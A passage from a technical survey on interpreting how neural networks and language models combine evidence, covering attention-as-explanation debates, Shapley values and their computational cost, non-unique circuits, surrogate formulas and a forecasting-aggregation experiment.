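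Hidden layers add to the mixing. In Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling, training adjusts the encoder, the relevance scores and the output layer together. If the encoder exaggerates one kind of patch, the output layer can learn to compensate, and the predictions will be just as good. Correcting only the encoder later would then make the network worse.

### Weights that can change without changing the function

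Suppose a hidden unit in a network like Douven's computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying everything inside the brackets by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives max(0, 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) and an outgoing weight of 0.3. The network's answers stay the same, so a reader can't conclude from the 20 that the unit depends strongly on the first source.

The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Douven's two hidden layers have 64 and 32 units, so about 3 × 10¹²⁴ arrangements compute the same function, not counting rescaling. If someone trains the network again from a different random start, unit 7 in the new network will generally be unrelated to unit 7 in the old one.

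Some quantities stay the same under these changes, such as the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output. Rescaling might turn weights of 2 and 3 into 20 and 0.3, but their product is still 6. However, Douven's network has 15 × 64 × 32 = 30,720 such paths, and a path has an effect only when both of its hidden units are above zero. Whether they are depends on all 15 forecasts, so the set of active paths can differ from one question to the next.

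### Attention and contribution

Attention weights seem to offer a way around this, because each one belongs to a particular source. But the network multiplies each weight by a value before adding. Suppose source P has attention 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while source Q has attention 0.1 and a value of 5:

> z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59

Q supplies 85% of the total despite having a ninth of P's attention.

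Even 0.09 may be a misleading measure of P's effect. If P were missing from the input, a network with attention pooling would recompute the attention weights so that they still added to 1. Q would get all the weight, and z would rise from 0.59 to 5. P's term is positive, but including P lowers z because it takes weight away from Q.

Now suppose that P and Q keep their attention weights, and that the output layer subtracts 0.4 from z and sets any negative result to zero.

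| Terms included | z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Q only | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.19 |

If P is added first, P contributes 0 and Q contributes 0.19. If Q is added first, Q contributes 0.10 and P contributes 0.09. As with the wet pavement and the sprinkler, the total is clear but the split depends on the order. The cutoff at zero causes this problem, and most networks have many such cutoffs between the pooled vector and the answer. Converting log-odds to a probability at the end wouldn't cause it, since a reader could still split the log-odds.

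### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a network's answers. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. The words are the sources of evidence that the network combines. If attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the answer.

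Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between ranking words by attention and ranking them by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each word's input. On a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation with a recurrent encoder ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. With a simpler network that encoded each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the weak agreement, because its vector at one word's position may contain information from every other word.

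They also shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text and found many cases where the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was in hospital records, where changing the attention did change the output when the network had predicted diabetes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

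Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also found that some of the datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains a network's predictions, because the network performed almost as well without learned attention weights. On two sets of news texts, giving every word equal attention lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01.

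Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler network that looked at each word on its own. They compared the results with those from other weights, including weights from an "adversary", a network trained to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
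|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. But the adversary also supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, because Wiegreffe and Pinter could train networks with very different attention from the original's whose outputs stayed within about 0.04 of it on average, with about the same accuracy. They concluded that whether attention explains a network's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which looks reasonable to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the network computes. Their results are compatible with attention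 being a plausible explanation, but give little reason to treat it as the only faithful one.

Later tests found that how well attention explains a decision depends on both the task and the network's design. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, introduced a test that sets selected attention weights to zero, rescales the rest, and checks whether the decision changes. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) used this test and found that items with low attention still played a significant part in an ordinary recurrent network's decisions. But on question answering, setting the highest weights to zero quickly changed the decision, and a modified network gave more faithful weights on other tasks too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary failed to produce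 different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may therefore be more informative when the answer depends on finding a particular item than when many words support the same answer.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the vectors that attention multiplies in BERT, an early transformer for text. BERT gives a lot of attention to the markers that separate passages, but the researchers found that the vectors for those markers are short, so the markers contribute little to the result. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, with almost no change in attention.

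A vector's direction matters as well as its length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution to the output of an attention layer, where a token is a word or part of a word, as

> contribution = attention × (length of the token's vector / length of the output vector) × cosine of the angle between them

The contributions add to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, attention alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contribution. Leaving out the first token, which receives a lot of attention in many models, raised this to 45%, and including direction raised it to 83%. The first token's vector tends to point away from the others, so it partly cancels them. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four models, contribution predicted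 the effect on the model's performance better than attention did. But contribution describes only one layer's output, and later layers can change how that output affects the final answer.

Pathologists' software still relies heavily on attention maps. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) warn that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to a diagnosis because of the nonlinear layers. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) call the reliability of such maps an open question and note that staining artefacts can receive high attention. They propose a statistical test of whether a patch with high attention differs from similar normal tissue. A positive result would show that the patch is unusual, but not that it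 influenced the diagnosis.

### When no source has a share of its own

Suppose two sensors measure the level in the same tank, and the claim is that one of them is faulty. The readings agree when both sensors work and disagree when one is faulty, and high and low readings are equally common in both cases. The claim is then true when exactly one reading is high, which makes it the exclusive-or of the two readings.

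Each reading alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves an even prior at 0.5, whereas the wet pavement in the sprinkler example was evidence by itself. Together, the two readings determine the answer. If we add them one at a time, the second gets all the credit for the change in probability. Shapley values average the credit over both orders, so each reading gets half.

No sum of separate terms can represent this rule. Let f be the first sensor's term and g the second's, with 1 for a high reading and 0 for a low one. The score should be 0 when the readings agree and 1 when they disagree:

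> f(0) + g(0) = 0 and f(1) + g(1) = 0

> f(1) + g(0) = 1 and f(0) + g(1) = 1

Adding the first two equations gives a total of 0 for all four terms, while adding the last two gives 2. Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem:

> score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both units receive both readings, so neither unit represents a single sensor. With the same weights, changing the first reading from low to high raises the score by 1 if the second is low and lowers it by 1 if the second is high.

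An explicit rule can't give the sensors separate shares either, but it can show their interaction in a table with four rows, and readers can see from its structure which other sources interact. A trained network doesn't come with a list of interacting sources. Fifteen forecasters form 105 pairs and 32,752 groups of two or more, and Douven's network could in principle treat any of these groups as stronger evidence than the sum of what its members provide separately. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in pathology, where two patches may each have moderate attention but provide strong evidence together. A map that colours each patch separately doesn't show this combined effect.

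### Several explanations for one network

Suppose two weather services agreed in every past case. A network that copies the first service, one that copies the second, and one that averages them would all fit those cases equally well. They would give different answers the first time the services disagreed, but you couldn't tell this from their accuracy on past cases. Someone writing an explicit rule would have the same data, but would have to state an assumption about how to combine the forecasts when they differ.

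Examining a network's internals may not show which algorithm it uses. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole on some task, and then try to work out what each piece computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this procedure gives a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

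Eighty-five circuits in the network gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activity. The search also ran in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to places in the network that matched their steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

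Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. The totals probably overstate how many explanations a person would consider different, since a circuit with one extra connection counts as a new one. But the two candidate algorithms do differ in their intermediate steps, and both passed the test.

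*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X feeds two units, A and B, which both copy it, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the output, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size, but intervening on a unit shows that each is incomplete. For example, if X is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. Several circuits can therefore seem to explain the same network because the tests are too weak, and better tests may rule some of them out.

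Having several interpretations of one circuit can also be harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a circuit always allows several, and a coarse one and a fine one can both be right. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, so most of the explanations they counted conflict with one another.

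*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in larger language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar evidence in three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, one question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", which requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

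Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Showing that a group of neurons controls an answer therefore doesn't rule out that other neurons could also control it.

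Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. On a practical view, two explanations are equally good if both predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations of how a network combines evidence, though, may predict different results when a source fails or a copied report becomes independent. If so, someone who relies on one of them needs to test it on those cases.

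### Which questions are hard to answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, also treated this difficulty formally, comparing models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. The models included a linear threshold rule, which adds up weighted yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold, and a multilayer network that also takes yes-or-no inputs and has hidden units like those in Douven's network.

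| Question | Linear threshold rule | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

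"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For the coNP-complete question, one counterexample quickly shows that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm in every case that no counterexample exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems combine both difficulties, because the computer must find a set of inputs and also confirm that no setting of the others overturns the answer. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still.

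The running example shows why the linear rule is easier to read. Suppose a missing report adds nothing, and the rule gives "true" when the log-odds are zero or more. With A, B and C, the total is 1.792. Removing A alone leaves 0.406 and removing B alone leaves 0.693, so changing the answer requires removing both. A reader can check whether A's report guarantees "true" by assuming the worst case for the other reports, with B missing and C present. The total is still 0.693, so A is enough. B is also enough, with a worst case of 0.406, so even a linear rule can have two equally short explanations.

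This shortcut works because each input's worst setting is the same regardless of the other inputs. With the two tank sensors, however, the worst setting of one depends on the reading of the other. A multilayer network can contain similar dependencies, so a computer may have to search through combinations of settings, and the number of combinations doubles with each added input.

Counting is hard even for the linear rule, because many different combinations can fall on either side of the threshold. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show that counting becomes manageable for additive models if each input has only a few possible values and the weights have limited precision. They also found that replacing a network with a sum of small networks, one for each input, makes the first three questions easy when the inputs have only a few possible values, but not when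 they are continuous.

These worst-case results show that some multilayer networks are hard to explain, assuming the standard beliefs about these classes are correct, but they don't show that a network trained on real evidence is one of those networks. A network with 15 yes-or-no inputs has only 32,768 possible cases, so a computer can answer all four questions about it by trying every case. The results also measure a computer's work rather than a person's understanding, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. For example, a computer can quickly answer the first three questions about a linear rule over 10,000 image patches, although nobody could read the rule from beginning to end.

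## What can tests of inputs and outputs recover?

A table of a network's answers to all 32,768 combinations of 15 yes-or-no inputs would describe its behaviour completely, but it would be too long for anyone to understand. Researchers use closed-box methods to look for a shorter description by varying what the sources report and recording how the answer changes. These methods don't use the network's weights, so outsiders can apply them to commercial models whose weights are secret.

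### Removing a source or varying its report

The simplest test is to remove one source and see how much the answer changes. In the Bayesian product, this means leaving out one factor. A network like Douven's always takes 15 numbers as input, so the tester has to substitute a value for the missing one, and the result depends on that value.

The logistic regression fitted earlier to the record of A and B has the formula log-odds = −1.386 + 2.773a + 0b, which gives a probability of 0.8 when both sources report.

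| What replaces A's report | Answer without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A's average value over all past cases | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A's behaviour in past cases where B reported, averaging the answers | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Nothing, with the formula refitted to B alone | 0.75 | 0.05 |

A's silence is evidence against the claim, so replacing A's report with silence lowers the answer a lot. Replacing it with what B's report suggests barely changes the answer, because B's report makes it likely that A reported too: A did so in 660 of the 720 past cases in which B did. All four calculations are correct, but we can't say how much A mattered without specifying what its absence would mean.

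*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes every removal-based explanation in terms of three choices: how to remove inputs, which behaviour of the model to measure (such as a single answer or the accuracy over many cases), and how to summarise the effects of removing different groups of inputs. A shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), fits 26 existing methods into this scheme. Because methods can differ in these choices, two of them can give different explanations of the same network without either containing an error.

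A response curve gives more detail than removing a report. The tester holds the other reports fixed, moves one through its whole range, and plots the answer. If both axes use log-odds, the product gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and the average of log-odds for three sources gives a straight line with a slope of 1/3. Douven's logistic regression takes in probabilities instead of log-odds, so the log-odds of its output change by the same amount when one forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.60 as when it rises from 0.89 to 0.99. The second rise in the forecast is about six times as large in log-odds.

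Averaging such curves over many cases can hide an interaction. With the two tank sensors, the rises and falls cancel, so the average curve is flat, as if neither sensor had any influence. Separate curves for individual cases show both the rises and the falls.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured a response curve of this kind for language models. They recorded how strongly a model favoured each possible answer to a problem, then showed it an answer proposed by a tool or a user and measured again. In log-odds, their formula for the proposed answer against any other answer is

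> final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the evidence

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found values between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested. If w were 0.4, a model that started with odds of 9:1 against a proposed answer would treat them as about 2.4:1 against, before it had counted the proposal as evidence. The value of w also changed with the wording, and was higher when the proposal came as a user's sentence than when it came as a tool's output.

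### Shapley values

Removing sources one at a time ignores what they do together. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes every combination into account. Let v(S) be the answer when only the sources in the set S are present. Someone adds the sources one by one, in some order, and credits each with the change that it makes on arrival. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

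> Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

The running example has three sources and therefore six orders. Starting from an even prior, and treating an absent report as adding nothing, the product gives these changes in probability:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.300 | +0.123 | −0.066 |
| A, C, B | +0.300 | +0.190 | −0.133 |
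| B, A, C | +0.173 | +0.250 | −0.066 |
| B, C, A | +0.257 | +0.250 | −0.150 |
| C, A, B | +0.333 | +0.190 | −0.167 |
| C, B, A | +0.257 | +0.267 | −0.167 |
| Average | +0.270 | +0.212 | −0.125 |

The averages add up to 0.357, the difference between the prior of 0.5 and the final probability of 0.857. But A's credit ranges from 0.173 to 0.333 depending on when A arrives, because the same report changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1.

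On the log-odds scale, A adds 1.386 in every order, B adds 1.099 and C adds −0.693, so the Shapley values equal the weights of evidence. They stay the same when the prior changes. On the probability scale, if only one claim in a hundred is true, the Shapley values shrink to 0.039, 0.032 and −0.024, although the three sources are as reliable as before. For a rule that multiplies likelihood ratios, log-odds are therefore the better scale for judging the sources. Someone who wants to know why this probability came out at 0.857 may still prefer the probability scale.

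Many programs compute a version called SHAP, which averages the model's output over the reports that an absent source might have given, instead of counting the absent report as zero. This changes even the log-odds result. Suppose B reports on 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. B's silence then has a weight of −0.693, and B's average weight over all cases is about 0.024. SHAP measures B's report against that average, so it gives B a value of 1.075 instead of 1.099.

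The larger difference is between two ways of averaging over an absent report. Interventional SHAP draws the absent report without regard to the reports present, whereas conditional SHAP draws it from cases that match them. In the formula fitted to A and B, interventional SHAP gives A a contribution of 0.3 to the probability and B a contribution of 0. Conditional SHAP gives A 0.175 and B 0.125, even though B's weight in the formula is zero, because B's report reveals something about A's. The interventional values are therefore the right ones for finding out which inputs the formula uses, while the conditional values describe how informative each source's report is. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that two widely used programs, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute the interventional version.

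### When exact Shapley values cost too much

Fifteen sources can arrive in about 1.3 trillion orders, but a program only has to evaluate each of their 32,768 subsets once. Every added source doubles the number of subsets, so this approach is infeasible for thousands of image patches, and the question is whether a shortcut exists.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the inputs are independent, computing exact SHAP values and computing the model's average output are equally hard. The proof requires the total of v(S) over all subsets of each size. For each of n + 1 values of a number z, it shifts every input's probability by an amount that depends on z and computes the model's average output. This gives n + 1 linear equations for the n + 1 unknown totals.

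Exact SHAP values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of decision trees, because the average output of these models is easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is #P-hard for a logistic regression that outputs a probability, even if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The same holds for networks with S-shaped units and for naive Bayes classifiers, which apply the Bayesian product to conditionally independent reports. An explicit rule that a person can read line by line may therefore have Shapley values that no known algorithm can always compute efficiently. If a logistic regression outputs log-odds instead, it is a weighted sum, and with independent inputs each SHAP value takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

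Independence is also a poor assumption for evidence. Two sources that both track the truth will tend to agree because they respond to the same fact. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that if the inputs follow a naive Bayes model, the simplest model of this dependence, SHAP values become hard to compute even for a function that just returns one of its inputs. Using past cases as the distribution doesn't help, because computing the values is then #P-hard in general. These are worst-case results, but with many sources people rely on approximations. Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that the approximations tend to make simplifying assumptions, which can lead to counter-intuitive explanations.

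### Comparing a network with an explicit rule

Shapley values describe one answer at a time. To find out what kind of rule a network follows, a tester can make the same change in many cases and compare the response with what an explicit rule would do. The three rules from the running example respond quite differently:

| Change to the reports of A, B and C | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Bayesian product |
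|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.628 | 0.645 | 0.857 |
| List the sources in another order | 0.628 | 0.645 | 0.857 |
| Repeat A's report | 0.671 | 0.689 | 0.960 |
| Strengthen A's likelihood ratio from 4 to 8 | 0.657 | 0.696 | 0.923 |
| Add an irrelevant report with a ratio of 1 | 0.596 | 0.610 | 0.857 |
| Make all three agree on a ratio of 4 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.985 |

A network that outputs 0.8 when three sources each give 0.8 is behaving like an average, at least for those inputs. If a network's output stays the same when a report is repeated but changes a lot when a separate witness's report is added, none of the three rules can reproduce its behavior.

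Networks can fail the order test even when they are trained to imitate rules that pass it. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) trained networks to imitate voting rules that combine many voters' rankings into one choice, treating all voters alike and all candidates alike. Most of the networks broke both principles, so renaming the voters or the candidates could change the winner, and renaming the candidates usually did more damage. This is probably because an ordinary network has separate weights for each input position, and nothing forces them to match. The test only makes sense for interchangeable sources, however. If one forecaster in Douven's network is better than another, swapping them should change the answer.

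Language models have trouble with several of these tests. Kawada and Kellis found that the order of the evidence affected the answer, and that repeated pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered a language model's confidence on nearly every measure, although evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change it. The model's confidence also did not reflect that some evidence was unreliable.

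Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested repetition more precisely with problems that have a known right answer. Two sources each give three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. A dependence setting controls how far the reports from one source share their errors, from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they are exact copies. The prompt includes all these numbers, so the correct probability for every problem can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

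Shao and colleagues then fitted a formula to each model's answers. It adds up the prior log-odds and the weight of each source, with one weight for sources whose three reports agree and another for sources that split two to one. The weights are in units of one independent report, so three agreeing reports should count as 3 at zero dependence and as 1 if they are copies. For the settings in between, the results were:

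| | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of three agreeing reports | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol match the correct rule almost perfectly. Haiku overcounts the evidence, giving exact copies a weight of 2.9 when the correct weight is 1. That multiplies the odds by about 6.1 instead of 1.9, so from an even prior, one source would move it to roughly 86% instead of 65%. Luna stays too close to the prior. Shao and colleagues ran only Opus and Sol with reasoning switched on, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model ability from that of reasoning. Real documents also don't come labeled with their degree of dependence.

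The same experiment shows that a model can follow a rule closely and still become less accurate. Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction to within 0.001 in all 744 problems, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044 because they were discarding good evidence. Luna followed it in only 165 problems, yet its answers moved closer to the correct ones. Anyone reporting a behavioural test therefore has to specify whether it compares the network with a chosen rule or with the correct answer.

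### Douven's forecasting experiment

Real forecasting questions have no known exact posterior, so forecasts can only be checked against outcomes. Douven compared learned aggregators with explicit rules for combining forecasts from 15 language models on 254 Manifold Markets questions. The learned aggregators, a network and a logistic regression, were trained on 160 questions settled before September 2025. Douven tested them on 94 questions settled after 1 September 2025. The training data of all 15 models ended before that date, so no model could have memorised the outcomes.

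The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25.

| Method | Brier score | Forecasts on the correct side of one half | Chance of ranking a true statement above a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% | 0.633 |
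| Always one half | 0.250 | – | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 0.657 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.313 | 51.1% | 0.498 |

The median of the 15 forecasts scored 0.343, and the average of log-odds did even worse. For the ten cloud-based models, the average of log-odds scored 0.360, against 0.312 for the average of probabilities. Douven didn't test a Bayesian product, which would probably have done badly with sources this overconfident.

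All 15 individual models did worse on these questions than a constant forecast of one half. Both learned aggregators beat every model, but only the logistic regression beat the constant forecast, and by just 0.009. The logistic regression improved on the average by 0.072, and always forecasting one half would have given 0.063 of that improvement. Much of the benefit of training may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The network did extract some information, since it ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance would, but its probabilities were too far from the outcomes for a good Brier score.

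The evidence for the gain over the average is mixed too. The network had a smaller error than the average on 62 of the 94 questions, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.002). The logistic regression did so on only 46, so its lower total error came from large gains on a minority of questions. Douven's significance tests compare the network and the regression with the average, not with a constant one half.

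The training questions may have put the learned aggregators at a disadvantage. Some had been settled before a given model's training data ended, and the models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on such questions than on later ones. An aggregator trained on them may learn to give a model more weight because it remembers the answers, and then give it the same weight on questions where memory doesn't help. Memory also strongly affected the cloud models' apparent lead over five smaller ones. The Brier score of the smaller models' average forecast was 35.8% higher than that of the cloud models' average forecast on the original 208 questions, but only 8.9% higher on the 94 later ones.

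Human traders did far better than the models. On the 208 questions, the average of the 15 models scored 0.266 (lower is better), while Manifold's prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132.

### The formula that symbolic regression found

Douven next tried to find out what the network had learned by using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that approximates a given function. The search starts with a population of random formulas, keeps those that fit well, and alters and recombines them over many generations. The result is a list that runs from short formulas with a rough fit to long ones with a close fit.

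The search needed outputs to imitate, so Douven retrained the network on 196 of the original 208 questions and ran the search 50 times against its answers. The simplest formula that Douven considered useful contains only two of the 15 models. If g is the probability from Gemini Pro and h the one from Claude Haiku, it is

> p = 1 / (1 + exp(h − g))

On the 94 later questions, this formula scored 0.243, close to the logistic regression's 0.241 and better than the original network's 0.264. Douven concludes that the benefit of learned aggregation comes from a few models whose errors complement each other, not from complicated interactions among all 15.

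The formula looks worse under the tests from the table above. If both models forecast 0.95, it returns 0.5, and it would do the same if all 15 agreed. Raising Claude Haiku's forecast lowers the result. Since g − h always lies between −1 and 1, the result always stays between 0.269 and 0.731, and a forecaster who stays that close to one half will usually get a Brier score near 0.25, however informative the sources are. The formula's score is only 0.007 better than the score from always forecasting one half. It shows that disagreement between two models carried some information on these questions, but it is not a sensible general rule for combining evidence.

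It is also weak evidence about the network. A surrogate has to match the network's answers, but Douven scores the formula against real outcomes and gives no figure for how closely it matches the network. Of the 94 later questions, 48 came from the original 208, so the retrained network had already learned from those 48.

Eight models appeared in all 50 runs of the search, including the four with the best individual scores and three of the four ranked 11th to 14th. Douven takes this as evidence that the network wasn't just picking the best forecasters. But all 50 runs imitated the same trained network, so their agreement shows that the search is stable. It doesn't show whether a network trained from a different random start would lead to the same models.

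The weights of the logistic regression are consistent with this. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get weights further from zero (rank correlation 0.48), while a model's individual accuracy had almost no relationship to the size of its weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, however, neither correlation is significant by the usual test, which requires about 0.52.

Douven's interpretation has some support from research on people. The design follows an earlier study of human crowds, in which Douven, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Patrick Stinson also trained a network to combine judgements and, according to Douven, traced the benefit to the same source. In related work on voting rules, Douven and colleagues found that groups whose members made less correlated judgements were more accurate, even after allowing for members' individual accuracy. These findings make the explanation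 plausible for language models, but they do not show that this network works that way.

### What a close fit leaves open

Any surrogate needs to be checked against the network on cases it was not fitted to. The formula that Shao and colleagues fitted shows why. For Opus and Sol, the typical gap between formula and model was at most 0.008 in log-odds. For Haiku and Luna at the middle settings, it was between 0.28 and 0.49, which is large given that a single report has a weight of only 0.62. The weights 2.640 and 0.672 therefore only roughly summarize how Haiku and Luna respond, and neither model follows a rule with those weights.

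A surrogate can be close to the network on average and still be far off in some cases. If two sources interact strongly but both report in only 1% of cases, a surrogate that leaves out only the interaction will match the network perfectly in the other 99%. The 1% it gets wrong may be the cases people most want explained.

A surrogate may also fail on new kinds of input. One that averages the two weather services that had always agreed can pass every check on past cases and still be wrong about the network. A closed-box tester can discover this by inventing a case in which the services disagree, but only if the tester thinks to try such a case. Testing every combination is impossible, since even 15 forecasts rounded to the nearest tenth give about 4 × 10¹⁵ of them. The network's response to an invented case may also be an accident of training, because no past answer shaped it.

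A surrogate can match a network's output for every possible input and still not describe its mechanism. With ten yes-or-no sources, one network could add up ten weights of evidence while another stored the same 1,024 answers separately. No test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart, but correcting one source's reliability would mean changing one number in the first network and all 1,024 in the second.

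*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) distinguishes a network's accuracy from the faithfulness of an interpretation of it. Accuracy can be tested without an interpretation, by checking whether the network's answers match reality. To test faithfulness, researchers change the network's internal activity as the interpretation prescribes and check whether the answer changes as expected.

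## What can be recovered from inside the network?

Tests of inputs and outputs can't distinguish a network that adds up ten weights of evidence from one that stores 1,024 separate answers. Researchers who can read the network's internal activity can look for the running total. Most of this work uses small transformers that researchers train for the purpose, because they need to know exactly what result the Bayesian calculation should give.

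### From a matching answer to a mechanism

Researchers begin the search with a task for which they can calculate the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives after all the evidence. They therefore can't use real forecasting questions such as Douven's.

Comparing the network's outputs with the exact posterior shows whether its answers follow Bayes' rule, but not how the network reaches them.

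Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. It is usually a linear regression, which multiplies each internal value by a number and adds the results. A probe can recover a quantity that the network itself never computes. Suppose the first layer of a network stores, in three separate units, whether A, B and C have reported. A probe can learn to multiply those units by 1.386, 1.099 and −0.693, and so give the correct log-odds every time. But the probe is doing the adding, and the network may do something quite different with the three units or ignore them.

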